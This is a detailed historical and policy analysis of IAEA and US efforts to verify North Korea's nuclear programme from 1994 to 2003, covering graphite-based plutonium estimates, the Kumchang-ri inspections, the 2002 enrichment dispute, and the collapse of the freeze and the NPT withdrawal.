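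### What the reactor's graphite could still show

The evidence in the 5 MWe reactor's graphite did not disappear over time, unlike the short-lived isotopes in the fuel. The graphite contains traces of boron, which naturally has about four atoms of boron-11 for every atom of boron-10. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 absorbs hardly any. The ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 therefore rises as the reactor runs, and because both isotopes are stable, it does not change after the reactor stops.

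In the method Kang described, inspectors would drill small cylinders of graphite, about 1 centimetre wide and 2 centimetres long, from 200 places in one quarter of the core. They would use the boron ratio in each cylinder to calculate plutonium production in the nearby fuel, then fit a curve to all the points to get the reactor's total. In his simulation, the method gave 42.84 kilograms, 1.1 percent more than the 42.39 from a fuller computer model of the same core. Both figures came from models, so the comparison tested the calculation, not real graphite. The earlier test at a British reactor is better physical evidence.

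A formula from de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, shows how clear the answer could have been during the freeze:

plutonium in kilograms = 31.96 × ln(boron-11 ÷ boron-10) − 44.97

The average boron ratio in 1994 would have been about 9.8 for one core (28 kilograms) and about 12.6 for two (36 kilograms). Laboratories can easily tell these ratios apart. In calculations for the reactor's whole history up to 2020, even a 2 percent error in measuring the ratio changed the plutonium estimate by less than a kilogram. Those calculations did not include errors in the reactor model itself, which would add to the uncertainty.

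Measuring the graphite would show how much plutonium had been produced in total, but not how much North Korea had separated. To find that, inspectors would also have had to measure the plutonium in the canned rods and subtract it from the total. They needed North Korea's permission for both measurements.

The delay did not harm this evidence during the freeze, because the reactor was off and the seals and cameras there would have made it very hard to replace the graphite unnoticed. That was no longer true once the reactor restarted. Wolfsthal reported in January 2003 that some experts thought a restart would complicate the method but not completely ruin it. They have been right about total production, in that inspectors could still use the graphite, if North Korea has not replaced it, to estimate all the plutonium the reactor has ever made.

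The method is now much less useful for finding out what happened in 1989. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimated that the reactor made about 50 kilograms of plutonium between 2003 and 2018, plus or minus about 8. Inspectors would have to subtract this later production to find the total for 1994. The uncertainty in that estimate is about as large as the roughly 8 kilograms in dispute, so they would also need reliable operating records for the later years.

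### The warning that the past might be lost

In September 1995 the IAEA gave North Korea a detailed paper on the information it would have to preserve. North Korea responded in June 1996 that the requirements were excessive and should depend on progress with the Agreed Framework. It also argued that the existing monitoring helped to preserve information. According to Blix's report in the United Nations note, North Korea said questions about "other" facilities would have to wait until "the time comes".

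The agency replied that it asked the same of every country with this kind of safeguards agreement, and that the other facilities were crucial. They included waste sites and a pilot plant that had made the 5 MWe reactor's first core. North Korea said it had dismantled the pilot plant, whose records might have shown whether it had made enough rods for a second core. Blix repeated his staff's warning that without an early agreement, any chance of verifying the declaration "might be lost". In November 1996 he told the Security Council that he could give no assurance that North Korea was preserving the information.

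The State Department was also worried about the evidence, but it did not think the freeze was in danger. Its officials told the GAO that the monitoring problems were not central to the Agreed Framework, because North Korea's nuclear programme remained frozen. One senior official said in November 1997 that the problems had "no alarming consequences" in the short term. But the United States had warned North Korea that if it failed to preserve information, work on the new reactors might stop later.

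The State Department was right that the freeze could continue without this evidence, and it did for another five years. But its reply did not fully answer the IAEA's warning. By withholding reactor components, Washington might eventually have persuaded North Korea to open a waste tank or hand over its records, but it could not have restored isotopes that had decayed. The waste tanks also mattered to the freeze itself, because altering the waste during the freeze would have been a breach that inspectors could have missed. The GAO added that long delays could cause the whole agreement to fail if the IAEA then found that it could not verify the declaration.

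In October 1998 North Korea offered a revised list of documents it thought worth keeping. The list covered only written records and did not include how North Korea would preserve them. The next month Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, told the IAEA Board that verification would be "difficult, if not impossible" unless North Korea preserved the information in a way the agency could check. The IAEA reported that by March 1999 it had found that the list left out documents it needed.

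From February 2000 North Korea let inspectors look at records to list and describe them. An inventory would make it easier to notice if a document later disappeared. But North Korea rejected a request to seal the records, so inspectors could not be sure that nobody would change them.

In May 2001 the IAEA proposed starting verification with two tasks that would take up to a year: examining a laboratory that produced isotopes, and measuring the plutonium in the canned fuel. In March 2002 three North Korean officials went to Britain to watch the agency calibrate the instrument it would use on the cans. But North Korea did not agree to the work. The agency held 17 rounds of technical talks, the last in November 2001, without progress on the key issues, according to its fact sheet.

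The IAEA estimated that full verification would take three to four years, even with complete cooperation. In April 2002 the consortium building the new reactors told the agency that the first key nuclear components were due in about the middle of 2005. To finish by then, inspectors would have had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002. In August 2002 the IAEA warned that further delay could hold up the reactors considerably. North Korea was still refusing to let verification begin, citing the slow progress of the Agreed Framework.

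## Suspicions beyond the monitored sites, 1998 to 2002

While the IAEA argued with North Korea about waste tanks and graphite blocks, US intelligence agencies were searching the rest of the country for nuclear work that the inspectors could not see. Froscher, who worked on the problem at the CIA, describes this search in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019) as fundamentally harder than watching Yongbyon. Analysts had earlier tried to judge what a known site could do, Froscher notes, but after 1994 they were looking for sites that might not exist.

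Between 1998 and 2002, there were two main reasons to suspect North Korea of nuclear work beyond the monitored sites. One was a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, which turned out to be empty. The other was a uranium enrichment programme, which was real, although people still disagree about how far it had advanced by 2002.

### What inspectors could have demanded elsewhere

The seals and cameras covered only five plants, so they could not detect nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea, such as the construction of another reactor.

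The monitoring gave some indirect protection against a hidden reactor, which would have needed thousands of fuel rods. Inspectors were counting the known stock and watching the only known plant that could make more. They had no similar check on enrichment, which needs neither fuel rods nor a reactor. Enrichment starts from purified uranium, and workers at Yongbyon were still purifying uranium concentrate outside safeguards.

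The IAEA formally had rights beyond the five facilities, because the safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in North Korea. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2002), a brief for the US Congress, cites testimony by the chief US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, that the Agreed Framework restricted the IAEA only at the two suspected waste sites and over the stored fuel rods. He said that any other nuclear programme came under the safeguards agreement immediately, and that the IAEA could demand a special inspection of it.

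The IAEA could use that right only if it could name a site and North Korea let inspectors in. It had named two sites in 1993, and North Korea had refused entry to both.

In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol to strengthen its safeguards, but North Korea never accepted one. A country that does must report more of its nuclear work, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and let inspectors into more places at short notice.

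Verifying a freeze on uranium enrichment would have required especially wide access. In a January 2003 essay for the Nautilus Institute, Fred McGoldrick, a former State Department official, wrote that North Korea would first have to declare the whole programme, from foreign purchases and centrifuge workshops to the plants that make uranium gas and turn enriched uranium into metal. Inspectors would then need broad powers to check whether the declaration was correct and complete. At Yongbyon, by contrast, both sides had known from the start which buildings to watch.

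### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Kumchang-ri is a village in the hills north-west of Yongbyon. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction there in 1989. Analysts became more suspicious when they learned that the military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working at the site. The piles of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and the dams and pipes could have supplied a reactor with cooling water.

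The suspicion became public in August 1998. According to the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*, US analysts believed that North Korea would need two to six years to finish the project. Officials disagreed about whether the digging already violated the Agreed Framework. Some South Koreans made much stronger claims. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* quotes an opposition lawmaker who said in October that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

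All this evidence was consistent with a nuclear plant, but also with other large underground projects. Quinones argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence US policy. He had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea, had visited the country often, and knew that it put many kinds of facilities underground. He urged the United States to demand a look inside before drawing conclusions.

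Froscher thinks that prior belief influenced the analysis. In 1994 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Four years later the DIA concluded that Kumchang-ri was a copy of the plutonium plants at Yongbyon. Not all the other agencies agreed.

US and North Korean officials discussed the site in Pyongyang in November 1998, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 18 November, 1998* (1998). They needed four rounds of talks to agree on a visit. North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and initially said it was for storing food. It asked for $300 million in return for access, and later reportedly for a million tons of food.

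The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes the terms the two governments announced on 16 March 1999. North Korea would give a US delegation "satisfactory access" in May and allow further visits later. The United States would start a project to improve North Korean potato harvests. US officials insisted that their food aid was humanitarian and not a payment for the visit.

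### What the US teams measured and found

The State Department sent 14 people, including technical experts. According to its report, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they worked at the site from 20 to 22 May. After an introductory tour, they spent two days underground, crossing the tunnels several times on routes they had planned themselves. They measured every underground area, videotaped the tunnels and photographed agreed buildings on the surface.

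They found a large complex in which the digging was almost finished, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock. They saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or tried to hide part of the site. Unfinished dams and an electrical substation stood outside.

From the measurements, US experts concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and layout for a plutonium reactor, especially one like that at Yongbyon, and were poorly designed for a reprocessing plant. But according to FAS, the experts also said that North Korea could use the space for such a plant after "substantial modifications". The State Department therefore said only that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present".

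Sceptics suspected that North Korea had cleared the site before the visit, because satellites had shown more vehicles and people there than usual. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* gives the State Department's answer that construction had not reached the stage when anyone would have brought in nuclear equipment. The bare rock supports this, because a crew can drive machinery away in a few weeks but would have trouble removing a nuclear plant's floors, shielding and pipework without leaving marks.

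A second US team visited the tunnels in May 2000. It had unhampered access and found them unchanged and empty, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

The visits ruled out a finished or partly built reactor or reprocessing plant at Kumchang-ri, but they could not establish what North Korea had originally meant to build there. Nine months passed between the first press reports and the first visit, long enough for the government to have abandoned a plan. The teams also learned nothing about other tunnels in the country.

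### What the false alarm cost

The amount of food the United States gave in return for access is hard to determine. Froscher gives 400,000 tons. NTI gives 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded in cash. But the United States had already donated 500,000 tons in 1998, before any agreement on access, and the Arms Control Association puts total US donations for 1999 at 600,000 tons. If aid would otherwise have stayed at the 1998 level, the United States gave at most about 100,000 additional tons for the visit.

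The suspicion also nearly ended the US contribution to the Agreed Framework. In autumn 1998, some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil, partly because of Kumchang-ri and partly because North Korea had just fired a long-range missile over Japan. Congress eventually approved $35 million, on condition that the president certify that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the agreement.

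The intelligence agencies also lost credibility. Froscher calls the episode an embarrassment for them and blames the habit of choosing the interpretation that fits an existing belief. In 2002, when US officials presented new intelligence about a hidden nuclear programme, officials in Seoul and Pyongyang brought up Kumchang-ri.

### Why centrifuges are harder to find than a reactor

The new intelligence concerned uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want about 90 percent. To enrich uranium, workers convert it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge makes only a small difference, so engineers connect hundreds or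 thousands of them and pass the gas from one to the next.

A centrifuge plant produces little heat and emits almost nothing, whereas a reactor like the one at Yongbyon gives off 25 megawatts of heat and a reprocessing plant releases radioactive gases. A centrifuge plant can also fit inside an ordinary factory building or a tunnel. McGoldrick wrote that such a plant is not difficult to conceal, because it has no features that satellites and other remote sensors can easily detect.

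Analysts rely heavily on evidence of purchases to detect centrifuge programs. Centrifuges need unusual goods, such as strong aluminium tubes and frequency converters that control motor speed. A foreign supplier or customs officer may notice an order for them. But many of these goods have other uses, and an order does not show whether the buyer ever built a working centrifuge.

### The purchases and the Pakistani connection

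According to Froscher, reports that North Korea was buying enrichment equipment went back to the mid-1980s. They became more worrying in the late 1990s, when US agencies learned that North Korea was getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan, possibly in exchange for missiles. In 1999 the US Energy Department reportedly described North Korea as "at the first stage" of an enrichment programme. McGoldrick notes that North Korea was also trying to get frequency converters from Japan that year.

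Clinton administration officials considered this a research effort. Robert Einhorn, then responsible for non-proliferation at the State Department, recalled that the early evidence was "very, very spotty" and showed North Koreans "shopping around". But the evidence was enough to affect policy. Niksch records that in March 2000 Clinton could not formally assure Congress that North Korea was not obtaining enriched uranium for bombs.

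Accounts of how much Pakistan supplied differ but are compatible. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002*, which collects press reports, memoirs and interviews, quotes a US military intelligence official as saying that A. Q. Khan, who had built up Pakistan's centrifuge programme, gave North Korea drawings, know-how and working centrifuges of two types. McGoldrick thought it unlikely that Pakistan had sent large numbers of complete machines. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that Khan had sent nearly two dozen centrifuges, which would have been enough to copy but far too few to equip a plant.

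In one of the clearest examples of North Korean buying, Yun Ho-jin, who had been a North Korean envoy to the IAEA for 14 years, ordered 214 aluminium tubes from a small German exporter in the spring of 2002. He said they were for a Chinese aircraft manufacturer, but according to press reports in Sigal's chronology, they suited the P-1, a Pakistani centrifuge. German authorities had the ship carrying them stopped in April 2003. The order is good evidence of what North Korea wanted, but these tubes could not have been part of a plant in 2002.

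### How the US assessment changed in 2002

Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told senators in February 2003 how the US assessment of North Korea's uranium enrichment had changed during 2002. In June a long intelligence estimate on North Korea's weapons included only a few comments on enrichment, which it treated as at least a research project. In July the administration received new intelligence that raised the estimated number of centrifuges roughly tenfold. By September the agencies had concluded that North Korea had started a production programme.

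Part of the new information came from one agent inside North Korea, who later fled. Sigal's chronology quotes a senior intelligence official who called it "credible single-source reporting". The agent's information led analysts to re-examine older material they had found hard to interpret. US intelligence also tracked shipments of aluminium tubes from Russia that summer.

The CIA told Congress that November, in a statement quoted by 38 North, that North Korea had begun seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001. The agency also said that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

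The private briefings were more cautious about how far North Korea had got. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, warned senior officials in September that no single piece of intelligence would settle the matter. He said he was highly confident that North Korea was acquiring materials for centrifuges, but he could not say where the programme was or how advanced it was. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had dissented from the 1993 estimate on plutonium, did not dissent this time. One former State Department official nevertheless judged from the purchases that North Korea was "five, seven, ten years or more away" from being able to produce weapons-grade uranium.

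A rough calculation shows how much depended on the size of the plant. McGoldrick cites a trade-press report of a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, each providing about one separative work unit a year. This unit is the standard measure of enrichment effort. Producing a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 190 units, so the plant's yearly output would be:

2,000 units ÷ 190 units per kilogram = about 10.5 kilograms

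The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of 90 percent material. The plant would need more than two and a half years to make that much, and about five times the capacity to make two significant quantities a year. A skilled designer could use less uranium in each bomb, but the CIA's figure still suggests a larger plant or better machines than the trade press described.

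### The October 2002 meeting in Pyongyang

James Kelly, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, went to Pyongyang on 3 October to confront North Korea. White House officials had written his remarks, and he had instructions to read them word for word. He told Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye-gwan that the United States knew about the enrichment programme and that North Korea had to dismantle it before the two countries could discuss anything else. He presented no evidence. Kim denied the accusation and, according to the North Korean diplomat Li Gun, reminded Kelly of Kumchang-ri.

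The next day Kelly met Kim's superior, Kang Sok-ju. What Kang said has been in dispute ever since.

| Who gave the account | What Kang said, according to the account |
|---|---|
| Kelly, November 2002 | He "definitely admitted" that North Korea was pursuing enrichment |
| David Straub, a State Department official in Kelly's delegation | He never flatly said so, but everyone in the delegation thought he had acknowledged it |
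| Choe Jin-su, North Korea's ambassador to China | North Korea was entitled to have nuclear weapons and more powerful ones |
| Li Gun, 2004 | North Korea was entitled to "even more powerful things than the enriched uranium" |
| Don Oberdorfer and Robert Carlin, historians of the two Koreas | The US team's reconstructed transcript contained no admission |

The Americans had no official transcript. After the meeting, the Korean speakers in the delegation went to the British embassy, which had a secure line to Washington. They set aside the interpreter's version and pieced together Kang's Korean words from their notes. The first message was headed "North Koreans Defiantly Admit HEU [highly enriched uranium] Program". Straub later wished he had written "acknowledge" instead of "admit". Kelly had asked no questions during the meeting, and nobody went back to Kang for clarification.

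The State Department announced on 16 October that North Korean officials had acknowledged the programme. It did so because *USA Today* was about to publish the story. Kerr notes in *North Korea Chronology* that North Korea has denied several times that it made this admission.

The accounts agree more than the public argument suggested. Both sides recalled Kang claiming a right to powerful weapons. He also offered to negotiate, and according to a North Korean statement of 25 October, he proposed to settle the issue if the United States respected North Korea's sovereignty, promised not to attack and did not hinder its economy. It would have been strange to bargain over a programme that did not exist, although North Korea might have been bluffing. Kang probably meant to be ambiguous, so that the Americans would believe the programme existed but could not quote a confession.

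Even a clear admission would have settled little, because nobody asked Kang how many centrifuges North Korea had, where they were or whether any worked. Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, later wrote that Kelly's instructions had kept him from exploring "what might have been an opening".

### How far the programme had got

The evidence that North Korea was buying centrifuge equipment is strong. It comes from several countries and covers several years, and Musharraf later confirmed the Pakistani part. South Korean officials questioned what the equipment was for and how much North Korea had. Their intelligence agency said the aluminium tubes could have been for missiles, and that nobody had yet shown that North Korea had the essential equipment for an enrichment plant.

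Almost nothing supports the claim that North Korea had a working uranium enrichment plant by 2002. On 17 October the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, referred to information that North Korea was "enriching uranium", but the CIA's statement the following month described a plant still under construction. McGoldrick concluded that North Korea was probably making and testing centrifuges and had not produced a significant amount of highly enriched uranium.

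Earlier in 2002, Admiral Dennis Blair, the US commander in the Pacific, had also told a Pentagon meeting that his monitoring teams had detected nothing. This is weak evidence against an enrichment plant, because centrifuges emit little.

The intermediate claim, that North Korea was building a plant, is the hardest to judge. On 7 October, US intelligence officers told the South Korean government that North Korea was certainly building one underground and that it could supply two or three bombs a year by late 2004, but they could not say where it was. Lim Dong-won, a senior adviser to the South Korean president, brought up the mistake over Kumchang-ri and asked for better evidence.

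Press reports mentioned at least three suspected sites. A Japanese newspaper, citing Chinese sources, had already reported a fourth inside Mount Chonma in 2000. According to NTI, a North Korean defector said that an underground uranium mill at the same mountain vented its fumes through Kumchang-ri, about 30 kilometres away. The story is hard to believe, since the US teams had found only empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

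Without a location, the IAEA could do little. On 29 November 2002 its Board asked North Korea to clarify the reports of enrichment. North Korea refused and accused the agency of siding with the United States.

In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the senior US intelligence official for North Korea, told a Senate committee that the US agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had bought materials for a production-scale programme, but now had only medium confidence that the programme still existed. Many people took this as a retreat from the claims of 2002, but the agencies had not withdrawn their finding about the purchases.

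North Korea removed the doubt about whether it had a programme by announcing in 2009 that it was enriching uranium and, the next year, showing visiting Americans a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. North Korean officials said work on the hall had begun only in April 2009, so it cannot have been the plant that the CIA described in 2002. But engineers could hardly have learned to make and run so many centrifuges in a year and a half, so they must have practised elsewhere, probably for years.

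The plant under construction in 2002 may have been at Kangson, a place near the capital that the IAEA has since described as an enrichment site. Satellite images show that its main building dates from the early 2000s, but not when workers installed centrifuges there or whether this was the plant the CIA meant.

Sigal wrote in 38 North that the analysts who expected the plant to take a full decade were right. They may have been, but the evidence doesn't establish it, because outsiders know only when North Korea first showed them a centrifuge hall, which may not be when its first plant began working.

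### Whether enrichment broke the Agreed Framework

Boucher said the programme violated the Agreed Framework, the NPT, the safeguards agreement and the Joint Declaration, in which North and South Korea had agreed not to possess reprocessing or uranium enrichment plants. Whether he was right depends on the agreement and on how far North Korea had got with the programme.

| Agreement | What it required of North Korea | Did buying equipment break it? | Would building a plant break it? |
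|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework: the freeze | Halt its graphite reactors and "related facilities" | No | No, on a plain reading |
| Agreed Framework: promise on the Joint Declaration | "Consistently take steps" to implement it | Probably | Yes |
| Joint Declaration | Not possess enrichment facilities | Not by itself | Yes, at the latest once it was finished |
| Safeguards agreement | Give the IAEA the design of a new plant before nuclear material enters it | No | Only if North Korea left the declaration too late |
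| NPT | Not make nuclear weapons or seek help in making them | Yes, if the purpose was weapons | Yes, if the purpose was weapons |

The freeze did not cover enrichment. A reactor at Kumchang-ri would have been a clear violation, because the State Department interpreted the Agreed Framework as banning new graphite reactors anywhere in the country. Enrichment does not involve graphite reactors, and Froscher notes that the text never mentions it. According to Niksch, US officials also spoke of a confidential minute that barred North Korea from building new nuclear facilities at other sites. North Korea has not acknowledged such a minute, so it is not a safe basis for judging what the country had agreed to.

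North Korea's promise to take steps to implement the Joint Declaration is the best basis for calling enrichment a violation. The declaration banned enrichment plants, and secretly buying enrichment equipment is not a step towards implementing that ban. North Korea could have replied that the same sentence of the declaration banned its reprocessing plant, which Washington had allowed it to keep until the new reactors were finished. But the Agreed Framework required North Korea to shut that plant and eventually dismantle it, and did not allow for a new enrichment programme.

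Gallucci had also told Congress soon after the signing that North Korea would violate the Agreed Framework if it had another nuclear programme and failed to put it under safeguards. His statement shows how Washington understood the deal from the beginning, but it does not settle when the duty applied. McGoldrick notes that the safeguards agreement required North Korea to provide design information as soon as possible before nuclear material entered a new plant, and nobody outside the country knew how close it was to that point.

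North Korea therefore broke a promise in the Agreed Framework while still observing the freeze. US officials argued about how much this mattered. At a State Department meeting in July 2002, Kelly pointed out that analysts still disagreed about when North Korea would have enough enriched uranium for a bomb. John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, later wrote that this was "true but irrelevant", because North Korea was already violating the agreement. Kelly also warned that North Korea might start reprocessing plutonium if Washington declared the Agreed Framework dead. In November, the consortium building the reactors suspended fuel oil shipments because of the enrichment programme, while the seals on the canned plutonium fuel were still intact.

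## The end of the monitoring and the loss of the spent fuel, 2002 to 2006

The monitoring at Yongbyon ended less than seven weeks after the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) decided to suspend fuel oil deliveries to North Korea. KEDO was the consortium building the light-water reactors, and it also supplied the country with 500,000 tons of oil a year. Its board consisted of the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union. On 14 November 2002 KEDO (2002) announced that it would suspend deliveries, starting with the December shipment, because of the enrichment programme. It would resume them only if North Korea took "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the programme. A tanker carrying 47,000 tons was already at sea, under orders to slow down while the board decided. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea*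 (2002), the board let it deliver its cargo.

North Korea responded four weeks later. In *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), dated 12 December, Ri Je Son, the head of its atomic energy department, told Mohamed ElBaradei that the freeze would end the next day. Ri wrote that North Korea had maintained the freeze on the understanding that it would receive the oil, and now needed its nuclear plants to generate electricity. He asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras from all the plants and warned that North Korea would act alone if the agency was slow.

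The electricity argument was weak. Burning 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in power stations would produce roughly 200 megawatts of electricity year-round, about 40 times the rated output of the 5 MWe reactor. In PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Orders U.N. Nuclear Inspectors to Leave* (2002), Albright also asked why North Korea would take the seals off a reprocessing plant if it wanted only electricity.

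### Ten days in December

ElBaradei replied on the day he received the letter. According to the IAEA report of 30 December, he asked North Korea to leave the equipment alone and proposed an urgent meeting of experts. On 14 December North Korea answered that the freeze was not a matter for discussion with the agency. It invited the inspectors to take down and collect their seals and cameras.

Meanwhile, the inspectors were still visiting the facilities outside the freeze. They went to the research reactor on 19 December and the critical assembly on the 20th. The next day North Korea began cutting seals.

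| Date | Place | What North Korea did | What the seals and cameras had covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December | 5 MWe reactor | Cut most of the seals and disabled surveillance equipment | The empty reactor, and 20 damaged spent fuel rods in a dry store |
| 22 December | Spent fuel pond | Cut all the seals and disabled all the cameras | About 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing some 25 kg of plutonium |
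| 23 December | Fuel fabrication plant | Cut seals | Large quantities of uranium scrap, and fuel-making equipment |
| 23 and 24 December | Reprocessing plant | Removed seals and disabled cameras | A small amount of plutonium oxide powder, and smaller amounts of plutonium in waste tanks |

The pond held nearly all the plutonium that inspectors knew about. The plutonium in the oxide powder was already separated and so closer to use in a weapon, but there was far too little of it for a bomb.

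On 21 December the IAEA sent North Korea a list of the equipment that had to stay in place, but North Korea ignored it. On 26 December the agency asked North Korea to let inspectors put the seals and cameras back, and received no answer. By then crews were preparing to refuel the reactor. An IAEA spokeswoman told reporters on 27 December that the crews had moved about 2,000 fresh fuel rods to a store near the reactor, 1,000 more than the day before. At that rate, a full load of 8,000 would have been there within a week. Wolfsthal wrote that the 2,000 rods were already inside the reactor, but the spokeswoman's account is more reliable because the agency still had inspectors at the site.

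Also on 27 December, North Korea wrote that the inspectors' mission had "automatically come to its end" and that they should leave. It said it would prepare the reprocessing plant so that it could safely store the spent fuel from its future power plants. ElBaradei replied that the safeguards agreement still required inspectors, especially while crews loaded the reactor or ran the reprocessing plant. The next day North Korean officials told the inspectors that there would be no response to his letter. The two remaining inspectors left on 31 December.

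About a hundred North Korean officials and staff watched as workers dismantled the monitoring equipment, according to the IAEA. The North Koreans covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, but the inspectors recovered all the cut metal seals and the memory cards and tapes from all 15 cameras, and took these with them when they left.

This material covered the last weeks of the freeze. The laboratory in Vienna could check that each seal was genuine, and analysts could watch the recordings made before someone covered the lens. The agency could therefore check whether anyone had tampered with the equipment before 21 December, but it could not check what happened afterwards.

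### The offer to change to ordinary safeguards

In his letter of 14 December, ElBaradei took note of North Korea's decision to restart the plants and said that the IAEA was preparing to apply ordinary safeguards in place of the freeze. He did not demand that North Korea keep the freeze. The NPT allows such plants to operate under inspection, so North Korea could have run its reactor again, and even its reprocessing plant, if inspectors stayed to measure what went in and came out.

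The agency needed time to work out which devices to keep. Seals that proved a reactor was idle would serve no purpose once it was running, but the agency would still need the seals on the spent fuel racks to keep the earlier count of the rods valid.

This change would have given up the main achievement of the freeze, which was to keep the plutonium in spent fuel. If North Korea had then reprocessed the rods under inspection, it would have had about 25 kilograms of separated plutonium. The IAEA's glossary suggests that a prepared country could turn separated plutonium into weapon parts within weeks. But inspectors would have known how much plutonium there was and where, and could have reported any attempt to remove it.

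North Korea refused, repeating its argument that the freeze came only from its deal with the United States. That was a reason to stop monitoring the freeze, but it did not apply to ElBaradei's offer, which rested on the 1992 safeguards agreement. On 6 January, ElBaradei told the Board that North Korea's claim to a "unique status", under which the safeguards agreement was suspended, was "legally untenable" (published by the US State Department as *Compliance, Not Defiance Only Solution for North Korea, IAEA Says*, 2003).

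North Korea also had practical reasons to refuse. Ordinary safeguards would have required it to allow the measurements and sampling it had resisted for ten years, and plutonium under IAEA inspection would have been much less useful as a threat.

### Withdrawal from the NPT

On 6 January 2003 the IAEA Board called on North Korea to let the seals, cameras and inspectors return and, as a first step, to meet agency officials immediately (IAEA 2003). Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

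The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* pointed out that the treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea said it had already given notice in March 1993 and had only suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. It now ended the suspension and told the UN Security Council that it would leave the treaty a day later.

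*Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), in the version from the state news agency KCNA, also declared the country free of its safeguards agreement. The government said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" and would limit its nuclear work "at this stage" to peaceful purposes such as electricity. It rejected the IAEA as the inspector, but said it might prove this through separate verification with the United States if the United States dropped its hostile policy.

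The treaty's members never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. ElBaradei later told the Board, in a statement that the IAEA quoted in its 2022 report, that if North Korea was still a member, it had to declare all its nuclear material and the agency should resume checking it. Otherwise, he said, only a 1977 agreement applied. Under that agreement inspectors had covered the research reactor and the critical assembly, so the 5 MWe reactor, the reprocessing plant and the spent fuel would have been outside any safeguards.

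On 12 February 2003, the IAEA Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council (IAEA, 2003). The Council adopted no resolution on North Korea until 2006.

Other governments had prompt warning of the breakdown. North Korea announced its plan nine days before it cut the first seal. Inspectors reported the cut seals at the reactor to Vienna the same day, and the IAEA (2002) announced the removal of the pond seals on the day it happened. No government or international body used these warnings to get the seals replaced. The IAEA had no inspectors in North Korea again until July 2007.

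### Could inspectors have picked up where they left off?

The IAEA's report of 30 December said that restoring continuity of knowledge would require new seals and cameras at the reactor, the pond and the reprocessing plant, and new measurements of the nuclear material. Wolfsthal worked out what this would involve in a paper he presented in Washington on 27 January 2003.

He began with the best case, in which inspectors returned to find all 400 cans in the pond and apparently unopened. They would still have to establish whether anyone had taken out the fuel and put something else in. He listed several clues:

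| What inspectors could check | Possible sign of tampering | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine silt on the cans and pond floor | Disturbed silt | Would show movement, not what was in the cans |
| Can numbers and positions in the racks | Cans in new places | Useful only if someone had recorded the old positions |
| The ring of about 20 bolts on each lid | Damaged or missing bolts | A careful crew could replace them |
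| Argon and oxygen inside the cans | Missing gas mixture | A can that had leaked would also fail |
| Weight of each can | A change in weight | Inspectors had earlier weights for only a quarter to a third of the cans |
| Loose magnesium and uranium oxide in the pond | Large new deposits | The pond already contained sludge |
| Radiation from a can or its rods | Readings unlike those of spent fuel | Could not distinguish the original rods from other spent rods |

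Between 270 and 300 cans had no earlier weight on record, a large gap given that about 130 cans together held enough plutonium for one significant quantity.

Inspectors could have closed much of this gap by opening a few cans at random. Suppose North Korea had filled 130 of the 400 cans with dummy rods. The chance that a random can was untouched would be 270 in 400, or 67.5 percent, so the chance that ten random cans would all be untouched was only about 2 percent:

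270/400 × 269/399 × 268/398 × … × 261/391 = about 0.02

A radiation reading would expose dummies made of steel or fresh uranium, but not substitutes that were also spent fuel, because inspectors had no gamma spectra of the original rods for comparison. Wolfsthal concluded that any confidence that the rods were the originals would rest partly on circumstantial evidence and judgement. He thought that verifying this to the highest level of confidence could take months or years, even in the best case.

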